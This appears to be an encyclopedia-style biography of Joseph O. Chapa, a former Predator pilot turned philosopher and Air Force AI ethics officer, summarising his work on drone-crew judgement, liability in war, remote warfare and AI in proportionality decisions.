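# Joseph O. Chapa: Air Force pilot, philosopher and AI ethics officer

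## Air Force officer and Predator pilot

Joseph O. Chapa is an American philosopher and retired Air Force officer who writes about the ethics of war, especially the ethics of weapons whose users are far from the people they kill. He flew the Predator, an armed surveillance aircraft controlled from the ground, often from thousands of miles away. He earned a doctorate in philosophy at Oxford in 2020, and in 2022 the Department of the Air Force made him its first chief responsible AI ethics officer. He retired as a lieutenant colonel on 1 October 2026.

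Philosophers had already written a great deal about remotely piloted aircraft, or drones, when Chapa began to publish, but few of them had flown one, and the crews seldom wrote anything. In *“Drone Ethics” and the Civil-Military Gap* (2017), Chapa complained that he could nearly count on one hand the crew members who had told their stories, and that scholars were citing one another in circles because they had nothing better to cite. Darren Cronshaw (2024), reviewing Chapa's 2022 book *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, thought Chapa was unique in being both an ethicist and an operator.

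### Career outline

The fullest biographies of Chapa are Marine Corps University's *Lieutenant Colonel Joseph O. Chapa, USAF* and Air University Press' *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa* (2026). The notes printed with his own articles fill in the earlier years, and podcast hosts announced his retirement in Prosthetic Gods' *Retired Predator Pilot Reflects on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

| Date | Degree or post |
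|---|---|
| 2006 | BA in philosophy, Boston University |
| Before 2014 | Pilot and instructor pilot in Oklahoma, Nevada and Missouri; two deployments, to Afghanistan and Europe |
| 2013 | MA in theological studies, Liberty Baptist Theological Seminary, by correspondence |
| 2014 | MA in philosophy, Boston College, as a captain on an Air Force study assignment |
| Between 2014 and 2017 | Philosophy instructor, US Air Force Academy; a major by June 2017 |
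| 2017–2020 | Doctorate in philosophy, Oxford |
| 2020–2022 | Air Force staff posts, the last of them on artificial intelligence |
| From 2022 | First chief responsible AI ethics officer, Department of the Air Force; later Defense Department liaison to the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington |
| By 2024 | Faculty member, Marine Corps Command and Staff College |
| By 2026 | Member of the Air Force Chief of Staff's Strategic Studies Group |
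| October 2026 | Retirement; postdoctoral post at the Applied Ethics Center, University of Massachusetts Boston |

None of these biographies gives the year Chapa became an officer or the route he took. His degree from a civilian university makes the Air Force Academy unlikely, which leaves a university training programme or the Air Force's school for graduates. He probably became an officer around 2006, since he retired twenty years after his degree and an officer normally needs twenty years of service to retire, but no published source confirms this.

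Chapa was an Air Force officer before he finished at Oxford. He was signing articles as a captain in 2014, and E-International Relations' *Author profile* lists him as both a major and a doctoral student. Lamar Johnson, a reporter for the trade outlet MeriTalk, mistakenly wrote at the time of the ethics appointment that Chapa came to the Air Force after Oxford. Johnson may have meant the headquarters staff, which Chapa did join after Oxford.

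By 2014, Chapa had more than 1,000 flight hours, according to the author's note in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and War in the Public Relations Domain*. He had served in two operational squadrons and a formal training unit, where crews learn to fly a particular aircraft, and had been a squadron's chief of weapons and tactics. Both military universities now credit him with more than 1,400 hours as pilot and instructor, and his publisher Hachette Australia says he flew many of them in support of combat and humanitarian operations. He is rated a senior pilot, one step above basic pilot. Aviators earn the rating through experience, and it is separate from rank. The Predator is the only aircraft these biographies name. His time in Oklahoma, where the Air Force trains new pilots, suggests he also flew other types, but he has published no breakdown of his hours.

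### How a Predator crew works

Chapa's most detailed short account of the job is *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, a 2021 chapter published by E-International Relations. He based it on interviews with 31 aircrew and support staff at two Air Force bases in March 2019. By then the crews were flying the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, but the division of labour was the same.

Two people sit side by side in a ground control station, a dark, air-conditioned room with several screens. The pilot, an officer, flies the aircraft, commands the crew and releases the weapons. The sensor operator, usually an enlisted airman, points the cameras and holds the laser on the target while a missile is in flight. Intelligence analysts elsewhere watch the same video and talk to the crew. The Predator carried two Hellfire missiles, each weighing about 100 pounds. Some scholars have called these aircraft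 robotic or semi-autonomous, and Chapa has objected more than once. In 2017 he wrote that no part of the weapons release process was automated, and that the autopilot was cruder than the one in an average modern aeroplane.

Predator crews may watch for a long time before a strike. The aircraft could stay up for about a day, with one crew handing the controls to the next. Chapa counts "long loiter times" among the things that let crews judge well, though he does not give a typical figure in the chapter for how long a crew watches a person before firing.

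Permission to fire comes down a chain. The general in charge of a campaign's air forces has operational control of the missions and may delegate authority over targets to the director of the air operations centre. When the aircraft is supporting troops, the crew deals directly with a joint terminal attack controller, an airman attached to the ground unit who directs strikes. The sequence then runs roughly as follows:

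1. The controller reads the crew a standard attack briefing of nine items, which include the target's location.
2. The pilot and sensor operator compare the briefing with what they can see, and query anything that does not fit.
3. The controller declares the aircraft "cleared hot", which permits the crew to fire.
4. The pilot decides whether to release the weapon.

The crews describe that last step as a real decision. A Reaper pilot whom Chapa calls Lieutenant Clifton had objected three times to strikes he thought were legal, and each time the controller agreed to hold off. Another pilot, Captain Andy, described a controller under fire who was so disoriented that he read out his own side's position. The two forces were about 75 metres apart. The sensor operator felt that something was wrong, the crew checked again, and they told the controller that he had just called in a strike on himself.

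Chapa contrasted these stories with a prediction by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who expected remote operators to be more willing than other combatants to wait for orders and follow them, because they are in no danger. A larger study that Chapa cites, by Air Force colonel Joseph Campo, gives his view some support. Campo interviewed more than a hundred Predator and Reaper aircrew, and 22 of them described stepping in to stop or delay a strike they had been ordered to carry out. But these are crews' recollections of their own successful interventions, so they show that a crew could refuse, not how often one should have refused and did not. Chapa wrote that he gathered his interviews for first-hand perspective and not to draw quantitative conclusions.

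He coined the term "phronetic distance", from Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, to explain how people so far away could exercise this kind of judgement. It means the distance between the battlefield and the point at which someone can still apply judgement to it. He illustrates it with two American attempts on Osama bin Laden. In 1998 a naval officer about 500 miles away launched cruise missiles that would fly for hours and nobody could recall, while bin Laden changed his mind about where to go. In 2011 the raiding party in Abbottabad could see what was in front of it and adapt. A remote crew is physically much farther away than the naval officer was, but phronetically closer in Chapa's scheme, because it can watch the target and change course until late in the attack.

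He did not claim that a crew sees what a soldier on the ground sees. He quoted General Stanley McChrystal's warning that people looking at a flat screen think they know what is going on when they do not, and suggested that the fair comparison was with pilots in ordinary aircraft. One of his interviewees was flying a crewed surveillance plane over Afghanistan when analysts mistook two figures at a culvert for men planting a bomb. His crew kept delaying the strike until the pair walked up to two adults and turned out to be children. They had been pulling sticks out of the water, as someone standing at the roadside would have seen at once.

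### Articles from inside the service

Chapa has been interested in the crew since his earliest work on remotely piloted aircraft. In 2013 he published an article on the ethics of these aircraft in the Spanish edition of *Air and Space Power Journal*, the Air Force's professional journal. Soon afterwards he restated one of its arguments in English in *Drones, Ethics, and The Indispensable Pilot*, an essay for CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security. He wrote that most ethicists considered everyone involved in a strike except the person flying, which was how some could describe remote war as riskless. In his view, they overlooked the soldiers the aircraft were protecting, the possible psychological harm to crews, and the consequences for a country that fights from its own soil.

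Chapa had developed the argument about home soil in Spanish. It rests on proportionality, the requirement in just war theory (the body of moral thought on when and how to fight) that an attack's harm to civilians not be excessive for the good it achieves. If an enemy kills an American fighter pilot asleep on a base in Afghanistan, the other dead will be military too, but if it kills a Predator pilot asleep at home near a base in the United States, her husband and children may die with her. Chapa thought her military value could perhaps be great enough that an enemy state might lawfully kill her even knowing this. He excluded terrorist groups, whose attacks are illegal whatever the target. He answered the objection that America's current enemies could not reach such bases by saying that nobody knew who the next enemy would be.

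This was an uncomfortable conclusion for a serving pilot to publish, since the families in question were those of his colleagues. It is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on one off-duty pilot being worth that much to the enemy, and his only support for this was the success of the American programme as a whole. The weaker claim, that a state which fights from home makes its home bases attractive targets, does not need the calculation.

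In the 2014 article, Chapa asked why the public believed so many false things about these aircraft. He began with a magazine story by Mark Bowden, who wrote *Black Hawk Down*, in which a 19-year-old "soldier" fires a missile on his first mission at the controls. Chapa pointed out that Air Force crews are airmen, that their pilots are officers, and that all of them learn the controls before they reach a combat squadron. He did not accuse Bowden of bad faith, because reliable information was so scarce that a careful writer could easily go wrong. He called this scarcity "the epistemic problem" and blamed it on al-Qaeda's and the Taliban's skill at publicity, the American government's lack of it, and military secrecy.

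His main example was the comparison with video games. Pilot and gamer both sit in a dark room in front of screens, so people assume that the pilot is as detached from the killing as the gamer. Chapa compared the pilot instead to an approach controller at Boston's Logan airport, who also works with screens and a headset. The controller could kill more than 250 people by steering two airliners into each other, yet nobody supposes that the controller thinks the aircraft are unreal. The example shows that the equipment does not by itself make someone detached. It does not settle whether *killing* through a screen is different, because a controller's job is to keep people alive.

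As a remedy, he wanted the Air Force to lead an international publicity campaign about what the aircraft could do and, in general terms, how crews told civilians from combatants. He asked only that the government promote information that was already unclassified or that it could safely release. He treated the secrecy itself as fixed. Critics of the programme were unlikely to accept this, since the secrecy was a large part of their complaint and the government could have relaxed it.

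The numbers are the weakest part of the article. Chapa conceded that reports of civilian deaths varied too widely to yield a precise rate, but wrote that it was "certainly" below one civilian for every two combatants and might be as low as 0.08 civilians per combatant. He compared this with ten civilians per combatant for the wars of the twentieth century. Those wars included the bombing of cities and long occupations, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether a Predator is more discriminating than another modern aircraft. He should also have been warier of the low estimates, given the epistemic problem he had raised himself.

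### The word "drone"

His argument about vocabulary was stronger. In the 2017 essay he traced the story that crews called their victims "bugsplat" to the name of a program that predicted how a bomb's blast and fragments would spread around walls and open doors. The program was meant to limit civilian casualties. The pattern it produced looked like an insect on a windscreen and did not show people. The military had renamed the program in 2003, but writers were still repeating the story more than a decade later.

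General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters in 2014 that they would never hear him use the word "drone", as Defense One's *A drone by any other name is … an RPA?* (2014) reported. Chapa also preferred "remotely piloted aircraft" at that time, since the aircraft are not unmanned, but he used both terms because "drone" was so common. In *The “Drone” Lexicon* (2019), he had a better objection, that the word now covered too much to be useful in an argument about ethics.

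His evidence was the war in Yemen, where the United States flew Reapers and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates flew the Wing Loong II, a Chinese aircraft of similar size. The Houthi rebels dropped small bombs from commercially available quadcopters. They also had the Qasef-1, which follows a programmed route and explodes when it hits its target. Chapa thought the Qasef-1 was really a cruise missile, and that "suicide drone" was a bizarre name for a machine with nobody in it. He admitted in a note that the boundary between drones and cruise missiles had never been clear. When the Air Force first set out to arm the Predator, in 2000, there was concern that doing so might break a treaty banning new ground-launched cruise missiles.

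Chapa proposed sorting these systems by what they do, by what they cost (a rough guide to their sophistication, from a $650 quadcopter to a $100 million Global Hawk), and by how the human and the machine work together. He was most interested in the last of these, which includes training, professional standards and the authority to call off a strike. Outsiders know a fair amount about these matters for Reaper crews and very little for Wing Loong crews. The working relationship between human and machine also explains the title of pilot. The Air Force at first called its Predator officers "air vehicle operators", though it insisted that they have pilot skills, and created a career field with "pilot" in its name only in 2009. Chapa thought the change reflected the institution that had grown up around the aircraft more than the hardware.

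Some people consider it a euphemism to avoid the word "drone". The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, argued in a commentary that a Predator, a police aircraft and a $150 backyard toy are all drones, and cited George Orwell on bland language that hides what it names. The criticism is somewhat fair to Dempsey, who wanted to replace one general term with another that sounded better, but less so to Chapa, who was willing in his 2019 essay to keep the word as long as writers specified which aircraft they meant, who was flying it, and how much control that person had.

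## Philosophy teacher, Oxford doctorate and the book on remote warfare

Chapa earned all three of his graduate degrees while he was an officer. He taught philosophy at the US Air Force Academy, the service's undergraduate college in Colorado, between his second degree, at Boston College, and his third, at Oxford. Hachette Book Group's author page, *Joseph O Chapa*, mentions the post but not its dates.

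The Academy also paid for Chapa's doctorate at Oxford. According to Oxford's catalogue entry for his thesis, *The Limits of Liability in War* (2020), the money came from a programme that funds advanced degrees for officers so that they can return to teach cadets. In the acknowledgements, Chapa thanked Colonel James Cook of the Academy's philosophy department for sending him on the understanding that he would return. His biographies list Air Force staff posts after 2020, but none mentions a return to the Academy or explains the change of plan.

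### Liability and the Oxford thesis

The thesis is about liability, not remote warfare. A person who is liable to some harm has lost the right not to suffer it. Suppose Agatha is about to murder Violet, and Theresa can stop her only by shooting her. Agatha had the same right to life as anyone else, but she lost it by attacking Violet, so Theresa doesn't wrong her by shooting.

Suppose the shot will also kill two bystanders, who have done nothing to lose their rights. Agatha still suffers no more than she is liable to suffer, so the shot passes the test of "narrow" proportionality. It fails "wide" proportionality, which covers harm to people who are not liable, because two innocent people would die to save one. If the shot would only break a bystander's finger, Theresa may fire, but the bystander still suffers an injustice. Chapa follows the usual terminology in saying that Theresa "infringes"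 the bystander's right, whereas an unjustified attacker "violates" it.

Philosophers disagree about how this applies to soldiers. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) revived the subject, held that soldiers on both sides are liable simply because they are fighters, and that ordinary soldiers are not responsible for whether the war is just. Since the 1990s critics, notably Jeff McMahan, have questioned whether a soldier defending his country against an invasion has done anything to lose his right to life. McMahan argues that he has not, and that the invaders are liable because they are responsible for wrongful harm, even if they could not have known that their cause was unjust.

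Chapa shared the critics' basic views that the moral rules of war are the rules of ordinary life and that states have rights only because individual people do. He avoided the critics' usual label, "revisionist", partly because the early modern theologians Vitoria and Suárez had already denied that soldiers on opposite sides are always morally equal. Vitoria and Suárez condemned an ordinary soldier only if the war's injustice was obvious to him, a much more lenient standard than McMahan's.

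The thesis consists of four papers. In *Just War Traditions and Revisions*, Chapa used an incident in Vietnam to argue against Walzer. An American patrol ambushed men who, according to its intelligence, were unloading enemy equipment from boats. At daybreak the soldiers found that they had killed fishermen, some of them boys. Chapa argued that even if the patrol had good evidence for its belief, the attack violated the fishermen's rights, and he expected Walzer's followers to agree. But Walzer holds that if a president sends the same soldiers to fight an unjust war, they do no wrong as long as they obey the rules of combat. On this view, a wrongful order from a president gives a soldier a justification that one from a colonel does not.

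A follower of Walzer could reply that the fishermen were civilians, unlike enemy soldiers, and that Walzer's theory has always rested on this difference. Chapa presented the asymmetry as a consequence of the theory that he found unacceptable, but he did not claim to have refuted the theory. Chapa (2021) later published a paper under the same title in *The International Journal of Ethical Leadership*.

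McMahan's side also has a difficulty. If liability depends on what each person has done, then an army cook on the unjust side may have done too little to be liable, while a civilian who makes weapons may have done enough. An army that had to spare everyone who was not liable could hardly fight. Chapa answered that the cook contributes to the threat by *signalling* it. When a soldier puts on a uniform and fills a post, the enemy has to reckon with a larger force. Military deception works the same way. He published this argument in a 2023 journal article, where he said it came from his dissertation. He added that signalling a threat is enough for liability, even for someone who lacks the means to carry it out. This explains why an army's size matters to its enemy, but critics will doubt that such a small contribution can make a cook lose his right to life.

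In another of the papers, on what he called duty killing, Chapa argued that some soldiers on the unjust side are not liable to be killed. In his view, people become liable for wrongful harm only when the risky thing they did was morally optional. Fighting is not optional for a soldier who has good reason to believe she has a duty to fight, even if her belief is false, so she keeps her right to life. The defenders who kill her may be justified, but they infringe that right, as Theresa infringes the bystander's right in the finger example. Deaths like hers then count under wide proportionality, so fewer wars will meet that requirement.

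The two arguments conflict. A cook with good reason to believe in his country's cause seems liable under one because of his uniform and immune under the other because of his belief. Chapa called the papers "relatively independent", so he did not present them as one system, but anyone who wants to know whom a soldier may kill has to choose between them or reconcile them.

The last paper deals with the deaths of people who *are* liable. Some philosophers discount these deaths when they weigh the harms of a war, but Chapa gave them full weight. In his view, Agatha's death is as bad as another person's, and Theresa may shoot only because something outweighs it. Enemy deaths therefore count among the harms of a just war. In *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure*, a prize essay he wrote at Oxford for the online journal The Strategy Bridge, Chapa made the related point to military readers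 that Achilles did his duty as a soldier when he killed Hector, and that people judge him for what he did to the body.

### Continuing harm

The remaining thesis paper, on "continuing threats", closely matches *The Ethics of Continuing Harm*, which Chapa published in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* in 2023. He does not say in the article that it came from the thesis. But the two share the same central idea and the same kind of imaginary prisoner, and in the article he thanks his Oxford supervisors, Cécile Fabre and Tom Simpson, for comments on early versions.

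He begins the argument with Judy Norman, a North Carolina woman whose husband had beaten and tortured her for years and threatened to kill or mutilate her if she left. She killed him while he slept. The trial court did not let the jury consider self-defence, and the jury convicted her of manslaughter. An appeals court thought the jury should have been allowed to consider it, but the state's supreme court disagreed, because a sleeping man posed no imminent threat. Many people still believe she was justified. Chapa thinks this is because her husband was harming her even as he slept, by keeping her prisoner in her own home.

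Norman also faced more beatings, so her case cannot show whether imprisonment alone would have been enough. To consider imprisonment separately, Chapa invented a case in which Agatha locks Violet in a comfortable building, feeds her well and never hurts her. The locks will open if Agatha dies, and Violet finds a gun. Chapa thinks Violet may kill Agatha to escape confinement for life, but not to escape a day's confinement.

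How much force a victim may use therefore depends on how severe the harm is at each moment and how long it lasts. Chapa compares the harm's total moral weight to the area under a curve. If *m(t)* is the severity at time *t*, the weight is something like the integral of *m(t)* over the whole period, so a mild harm that lasts for years can weigh as much as a severe one that lasts for days. He allows that the weight may not build up evenly, since the first or last days of imprisonment may be the worst.

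This helps with an old puzzle about invasion. Suppose an army marches in, replaces the government and promises to hurt nobody who does not resist. International law permits the victims to fight, but it is hard to see why they may kill soldiers who threaten only their political freedom. Chapa answers that losing self-government indefinitely justifies killing, though losing it for a week might not. His real-world example is Russia's almost bloodless seizure of Crimea in 2014.

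Chapa does not say how long an occupation must last before killing to prevent it becomes proportionate, and a figure would be hard to name. Defenders must also decide at the start, when they can only guess how long the invaders mean to stay. Chapa concedes that if the Soviet Union in 1939 had wanted Finnish territory for only a couple of years, Finland's armed resistance might in theory have been disproportionate. He thinks such cases are exceedingly rare, because people who fight over who governs seldom want to govern temporarily.

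### Killing without physical risk

In his work on remote warfare, Chapa had to address a different objection. Soldiers have traditionally earned respect by risking their lives, and a Predator crew in Nevada takes no such risk. Robert Sparrow wrote in *War without virtue?* that long-range robotic weapons called into question the relevance of the martial virtues, which are the character traits soldiers are thought to need, above all courage. The American military was divided too. When defence secretary Leon Panetta announced a medal for drone operators that would outrank the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, he caused an outcry. In *Martial and moral courage in teleoperated warfare*, Sparrow (2015) interpreted the outcry as a sign of deep ambivalence about whether operating drones was an honourable way to fight.

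A killing can be just without being honourable. Someone who is liable to be killed has lost the right not to be killed, and the killer's safety does not restore it. Chapa's early arguments were mostly about honour. Colonel M. Shane Riza had argued in 2014 that remotely piloted aircraft and robotic weapons threatened the Air Force's warrior ethos. In *The Just Warrior Ethos*, Chapa and Blair (2016) replied that Riza had misunderstood these aircraft's place in military history and their relation to risk. They drew from early just war thinkers an ethos of humility and charity that treats war as a last resort. A remote pilot can have that ethos just as an infantryman can, though treating war as a last resort is mainly a matter for governments, since pilots do not choose their wars.

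Chapa published two more articles on the problem in 2018, one on the martial virtues and one on risk and sacrifice. In the second he argued that a remote pilot who kills to defend another person can be making a sacrifice, because he risks psychological harm and acts largely for someone else's sake. He also thought that remotely piloted aircraft had put the greatest possible distance between pilot and enemy, since no enemy can be farther away than the other side of the earth.

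The sacrifice argument depends on how great the psychological risk is. Four years later, in his book, Chapa wrote that post-traumatic stress disorder was much less common among crews than films suggest. That makes the sacrifice smaller. He could still appeal to moral injury, the damage people suffer when they do or witness something that violates their deepest beliefs about how to treat human beings, though he wrote that its prevalence needed further study.

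The argument from virtue does not depend on anyone suffering. In a 2019 review essay for The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing: Military Virtues*, Chapa described a Reaper crew supporting friendly troops in a village battle in 2015. The controller on the ground asked the crew to strike a group of fighters, but the sensor operator thought they were too well organised and too well equipped to be the enemy. The controller looked at the video and insisted two or three times that they were not his men. The pilot still refused to fire. Eight to ten minutes later, when the shooting had stopped, the controller realised that they were his men.

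Nobody in the crew was in danger, so they did not need physical courage. Chapa thought they had needed other virtues from Aristotle's list, such as justice and practical wisdom, and had needed them before the call came, because it is too late to start building character in the middle of a dilemma. But he did not consider every useful military trait a virtue. For Aristotle, a virtue helps a person flourish as a human being. The book under review listed obedience, discipline and professionalism among fourteen military virtues, and Chapa objected that an SS man could be obedient.

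### *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*

Chapa brought these arguments together in *Is Remote Warfare Moral? Weighing Issues of Life and Death from 7,000 Miles*, which PublicAffairs published in July 2022. He wrote it for general readers and added interviews with operators, commanders, psychologists and a chaplain. In a review for the Independent Institute, Christopher J. Coyne of George Mason University identified distance as its unifying theme.

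After a history of the Predator and the Reaper, Chapa disputes the claim that war without risk is not really war. He rejects the idea that war is a duel in which each side earns the right to kill by giving the other a chance to kill it. According to Christopher Kuennen (2023), an Air Force captain who reviewed the book for National Defense University Press, Chapa defines war as the sometimes justified, always tragic defence of a political community. On that definition, a combatant's permission to kill comes from the unjust threat to the community, whether or not he is in danger himself.

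He then turns to the crews' state of mind. Christine Sixta Rinehart (2023), in *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral*, notes his contrast between a target that may be eight thousand miles away and a screen eighteen inches away. As he had in 2014, Chapa denies that crews treat killing as a video game. He also denies that most of them are broken by it. He found them, with some exceptions, emotionally engaged in the work and "not ravaged by PTSD".

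Chapa returns to his ideas about liability in the chapter on targeting. He argues that decision-makers should first ask whether the person is a threat, and then whether force is necessary and proportionate. The literary agency InkWell Management advertises the killing of Qasem Soleimani, the Iranian general who died in an American drone strike in Baghdad in January 2020, as one of the cases Chapa analyses. By these tests, the strike was just only if Soleimani posed an unjust threat, killing him was necessary to stop it, and the harm to others was not excessive. The crew's safety does not affect these tests, which would also apply to a missile fired from a crewed jet.

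Chapa next asks who exercises judgment, and where. He renames the "phronetic distance" of his 2021 chapter the "judgment gap", and again tells stories of crews who objected to a strike. Kirkus Reviews mentions one who had noticed a child in the field of fire.

Cronshaw, an Australian army chaplain, liked the chapter on virtue best. In it, Chapa argues that different jobs call for different amounts of each virtue. A drone crew needs less physical courage than an infantryman and more practical wisdom, but both must be able to kill without losing their respect for human dignity. Kuennen took him to mean that the martial virtues are whatever qualities help people fight unjust threats well. If Kuennen is right, drone crews can easily meet this standard, which is looser than the one Chapa applied in 2019, when he asked whether a trait was good for the person as well as for the army.

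### The reviewers' objections

An anonymous reviewer in Publishers Weekly called the book "nuanced if somewhat self-serving" in April 2022. The reviewer thought that Chapa's experience gave his conclusions weight, but that they felt "preordained" and that he avoided some of the larger questions he had raised, such as whether remote weapons will encourage leaders to start more wars. Chapa was aware of the danger, since Kirkus quotes him as writing that these weapons "threaten to make warfare commonplace".

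Kuennen made a similar but friendlier observation, writing that the book "often reads as a defense of the moral capacity" of crews, whom the public had stereotyped as either gamers or trauma victims. He objected instead that Chapa spent too long on two decades of Air Force experience and too little on how, for instance, a cyber operator might exercise the same kind of judgement. Rinehart wanted more about sensor operators and asked whether the United States had in fact used these aircraft ethically in the war on terror.

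Chapa was defending his own profession when he wrote about the crews, but he has a good answer to the charge of self-interest. He gave reasons that outsiders can check, and the refusals he describes are hard to reconcile with the idea that crews are detached or merely obedient. However, as in his 2021 chapter, his evidence comes largely from crews describing their own good decisions.

His answer on policy is much weaker. He concludes, as Coyne quotes him, that remote operations "can be just as discriminate, proportionate, and necessary as their traditionally piloted counterparts". That is a claim about what the aircraft make possible, and it would be true even if governments had used them badly. It also compares one drone strike with one strike by a crewed aircraft, when the worry is that drones lead to strikes that nobody would have sent a crewed aircraft to make.

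Coyne doubted that anyone could apply the tests in practice. He cited the journalist David Rohde, whom the Taliban held for seven months. Rohde found the sound of drones overhead terrifying because nobody on the ground could tell whom they were following, and villagers with no ties to the Taliban lived with the same fear. Chapa counts long loiter times among the things that help crews judge well, but those hours of watching also frighten the people below. A full account of proportionality would have to include that fear.

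Chapa came closer to the policy question a year later, in *The Ethics of Continuing Harm*. Its last case is Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen whom the United States killed as an al-Qaeda leader. The Obama administration had said that al-Aulaqi posed a "continuing and imminent threat". Chapa found this misleading, because a threat cannot remain imminent for a year and a half. Al-Aulaqi did threaten American lives, Chapa wrote, but he had not invaded or occupied anything, so the argument that helps justify resistance to an invasion does not apply to him. Chapa acknowledged that this might cast doubt on the justification for America's wars against transnational terrorist groups, in which the Predator had become famous, but he treated that question as outside the article's scope.

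## The Air Force's first chief responsible AI ethics officer

After Oxford, Chapa became a staff officer in the Air Force Warfighting Integration Capability, a planning office. Leishman (2022), in *Joseph Chapa Promoted to Chief Responsible AI Ethics Officer at Air Force*, describes its job as finding investments that would expand what the service could do in combat. In July 2021, Chapa took over the Artificial Intelligence Cross-Functional Team on the Air Staff, the headquarters staff that serves the Air Force's most senior general.

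The team was at work by 2018. Michael Kanaan, one of its three co-chairs, announced it at a conference in Virginia, and Inside Defense reported that it would write an AI strategy for the whole service and consider how to build the technology into all its systems. Ethics was part of the team's work well before Chapa led it. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Annex to The Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) made the team and the Air Force Research Laboratory jointly responsible for leading public discussion of the ethical, moral and legal use of AI. The only objective under that heading was to "engage in dialogue", so the team had nothing to enforce.

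### Appointment and powers

On 1 February 2022, the trade outlet FedScoop reported Chapa's appointment in Jones's *Air Force names Joe Chapa as chief responsible AI ethics officer* (2022). MeriTalk took the news from Chapa's LinkedIn page and quoted him as saying he would be "working at the intersection of military technology and ethics". It expected him to work with the department's chief technology, information security and data officers.

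The post served the whole Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. Hansen reports in *Air Force Names Col. Bryan Sparkman Deputy CDAO* that by April 2024 the post belonged to the department's Chief Data and AI Office, which began in 2017 as the Chief Data Office and took on AI in 2021. The post may have started in another office, since a January 2023 book review from NDU Press (2023) still called Chapa an Air Staff officer.

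The official description of the job is one sentence in a photo caption for Airman Magazine, the Air Force's own magazine, where Robinson (2024) wrote that Chapa "helps ensure" that the service adopts AI responsibly, ethically and with a nuanced approach. No published description gives him the power to approve a system, stop one or order a test. When Chandra Donelson became the department's acting chief data and AI officer in 2024, Executive Gov listed its strategy for ethical AI among her duties. Chapa was therefore probably an adviser, and as a lieutenant colonel, he was junior to most of the generals and senior civilians who run large weapons programmes.

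### The Defense Department's five principles

The standards he was advising on came from above the Air Force. The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020:

- Responsible: people use appropriate judgement and care, and remain answerable for how they develop and use a system.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the staff involved understand the technology, and others can audit its data sources, design and documentation.
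- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers test its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

The Pentagon-wide Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) says on a page titled *Responsible AI* that it does not develop or deploy AI that is inconsistent with these principles. It also offers a toolkit to help staff find and reduce risks at each stage of a product's life. The principles are too general for an engineer to apply directly, but an ethics officer can help turn them into specific questions. For example, if a squadron that will fly over snow wants software to pick out vehicles in aerial video, someone should ask whether the developers tested it over snow ("reliable"), and who can turn it off during a mission and how quickly ("governable").

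No published account describes Chapa doing this for a particular Air Force system or names a system that changed because of his advice. His public work in the post was mostly explanation. In May 2022, for example, Air Combat Command, which runs the service's fighter and drone units, filmed six airmen talking about AI at a base in Virginia. *DAF talks Artificial Intelligence* (Molden, 2022) records Chapa's part, on why ethics and AI must go together.

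### Human judgement and targeting

Chapa came to AI through his work on drone crews. He ended his 2021 chapter for E-International Relations, based on interviews with Reaper crews, by warning that militaries might erode human judgement as they brought AI into targeting. He wrote that developers and commanders should ask where judgement "ought to be preserved" as well as which tasks a machine could do. Captain Andy, the pilot whose crew stopped a controller from calling in a strike on himself, had told Chapa that a robot will shoot if you give it a location and tell it to.

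Chapa thought commanders mattered as much as technology, because a pilot needs their support when deciding not to fire. Crews repeatedly told him that they would have that support, though not all agreed. He was less sure about crews in other countries that were acquiring the aircraft. An air force's commanders could presumably also stop supporting such decisions if they trusted software too much.

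The interviews are better evidence for this point about commanders than for the warning about AI. In the two most striking cases, people both made the mistake and caught it. The controller read out the wrong position, and analysts mistook children at a culvert for men planting a bomb. A simple program that compared the target's coordinates with those of friendly troops might have caught the first error. Chapa would have needed to compare crews with machines to show that automation would make targeting worse, and in 2021 there was little basis for that comparison.

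A few weeks after the chapter appeared, he published "Trust and Tech", an essay on AI education in the military, in the online journal War on the Rocks. Such education later became his main practical proposal.

### AI and proportionality

He made the full argument for it in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, which the journal *Existenz* first published in February 2024, although it appears in the Spring 2022 issue. He was ethics officer at both times.

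Most writing on the ethics of military AI is about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Chapa considered a more ordinary case, in which a commander uses AI to understand the battlefield and then decides for himself whether to attack. The commander has to weigh the good he expects the attack to do against the harm he expects it to cause. If the software gives him wrong information about who is in a building, his assessment will be wrong too.

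Chapa borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit to describe this kind of error. An attack is permissible in the "evidence-relative" sense if it is proportionate on the evidence the commander has, and in the "fact-relative" sense if it is proportionate given what actually happens. Suppose a commander can achieve an objective in two ways. He has good reason to think that plan A will kill ten civilians and plan B a hundred, and the objective is worth ten civilian lives but not a hundred. He chooses A, but the evidence turns out to be misleading, and A kills a hundred civilians when B would have killed ten. The commander is not to blame, but ninety more people died than would have under plan B.

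Philosophers tend to treat the two senses as rivals. Critics of the fact-relative sense, such as Henry Shue, object that a rule cannot guide a commander if it depends on facts he has no way of knowing. Chapa thought the fact-relative sense was useful for judging the result and the other for judging the person. He then pointed out that they are connected, because a commander who means to obey the principle will cause less harm if better evidence lets him predict it more accurately. The commander can do little about his evidence at the moment of decision, but the institution that trained and equipped him could have done a good deal to improve it beforehand. Chapa concluded that the institution has a moral obligation to do so wherever feasible.

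He thought proportionality was still useful despite uncertainty, and he used the history of bombing to show why. Air forces measure accuracy by "circular error probable", the radius of a circle that contains half the bombs dropped at a target. For American bombers in the Second World War, it was about 1,200 feet. In one raid in 1944, 47 aircraft dropped 376 bombs on the Yawata steelworks in Japan, and one hit the target area. Laser guidance cut the figure to 25 feet during the Vietnam War. But however small the circle is, half the bombs fall outside it, so commanders have always had to judge an attack by what the weapon will probably do.

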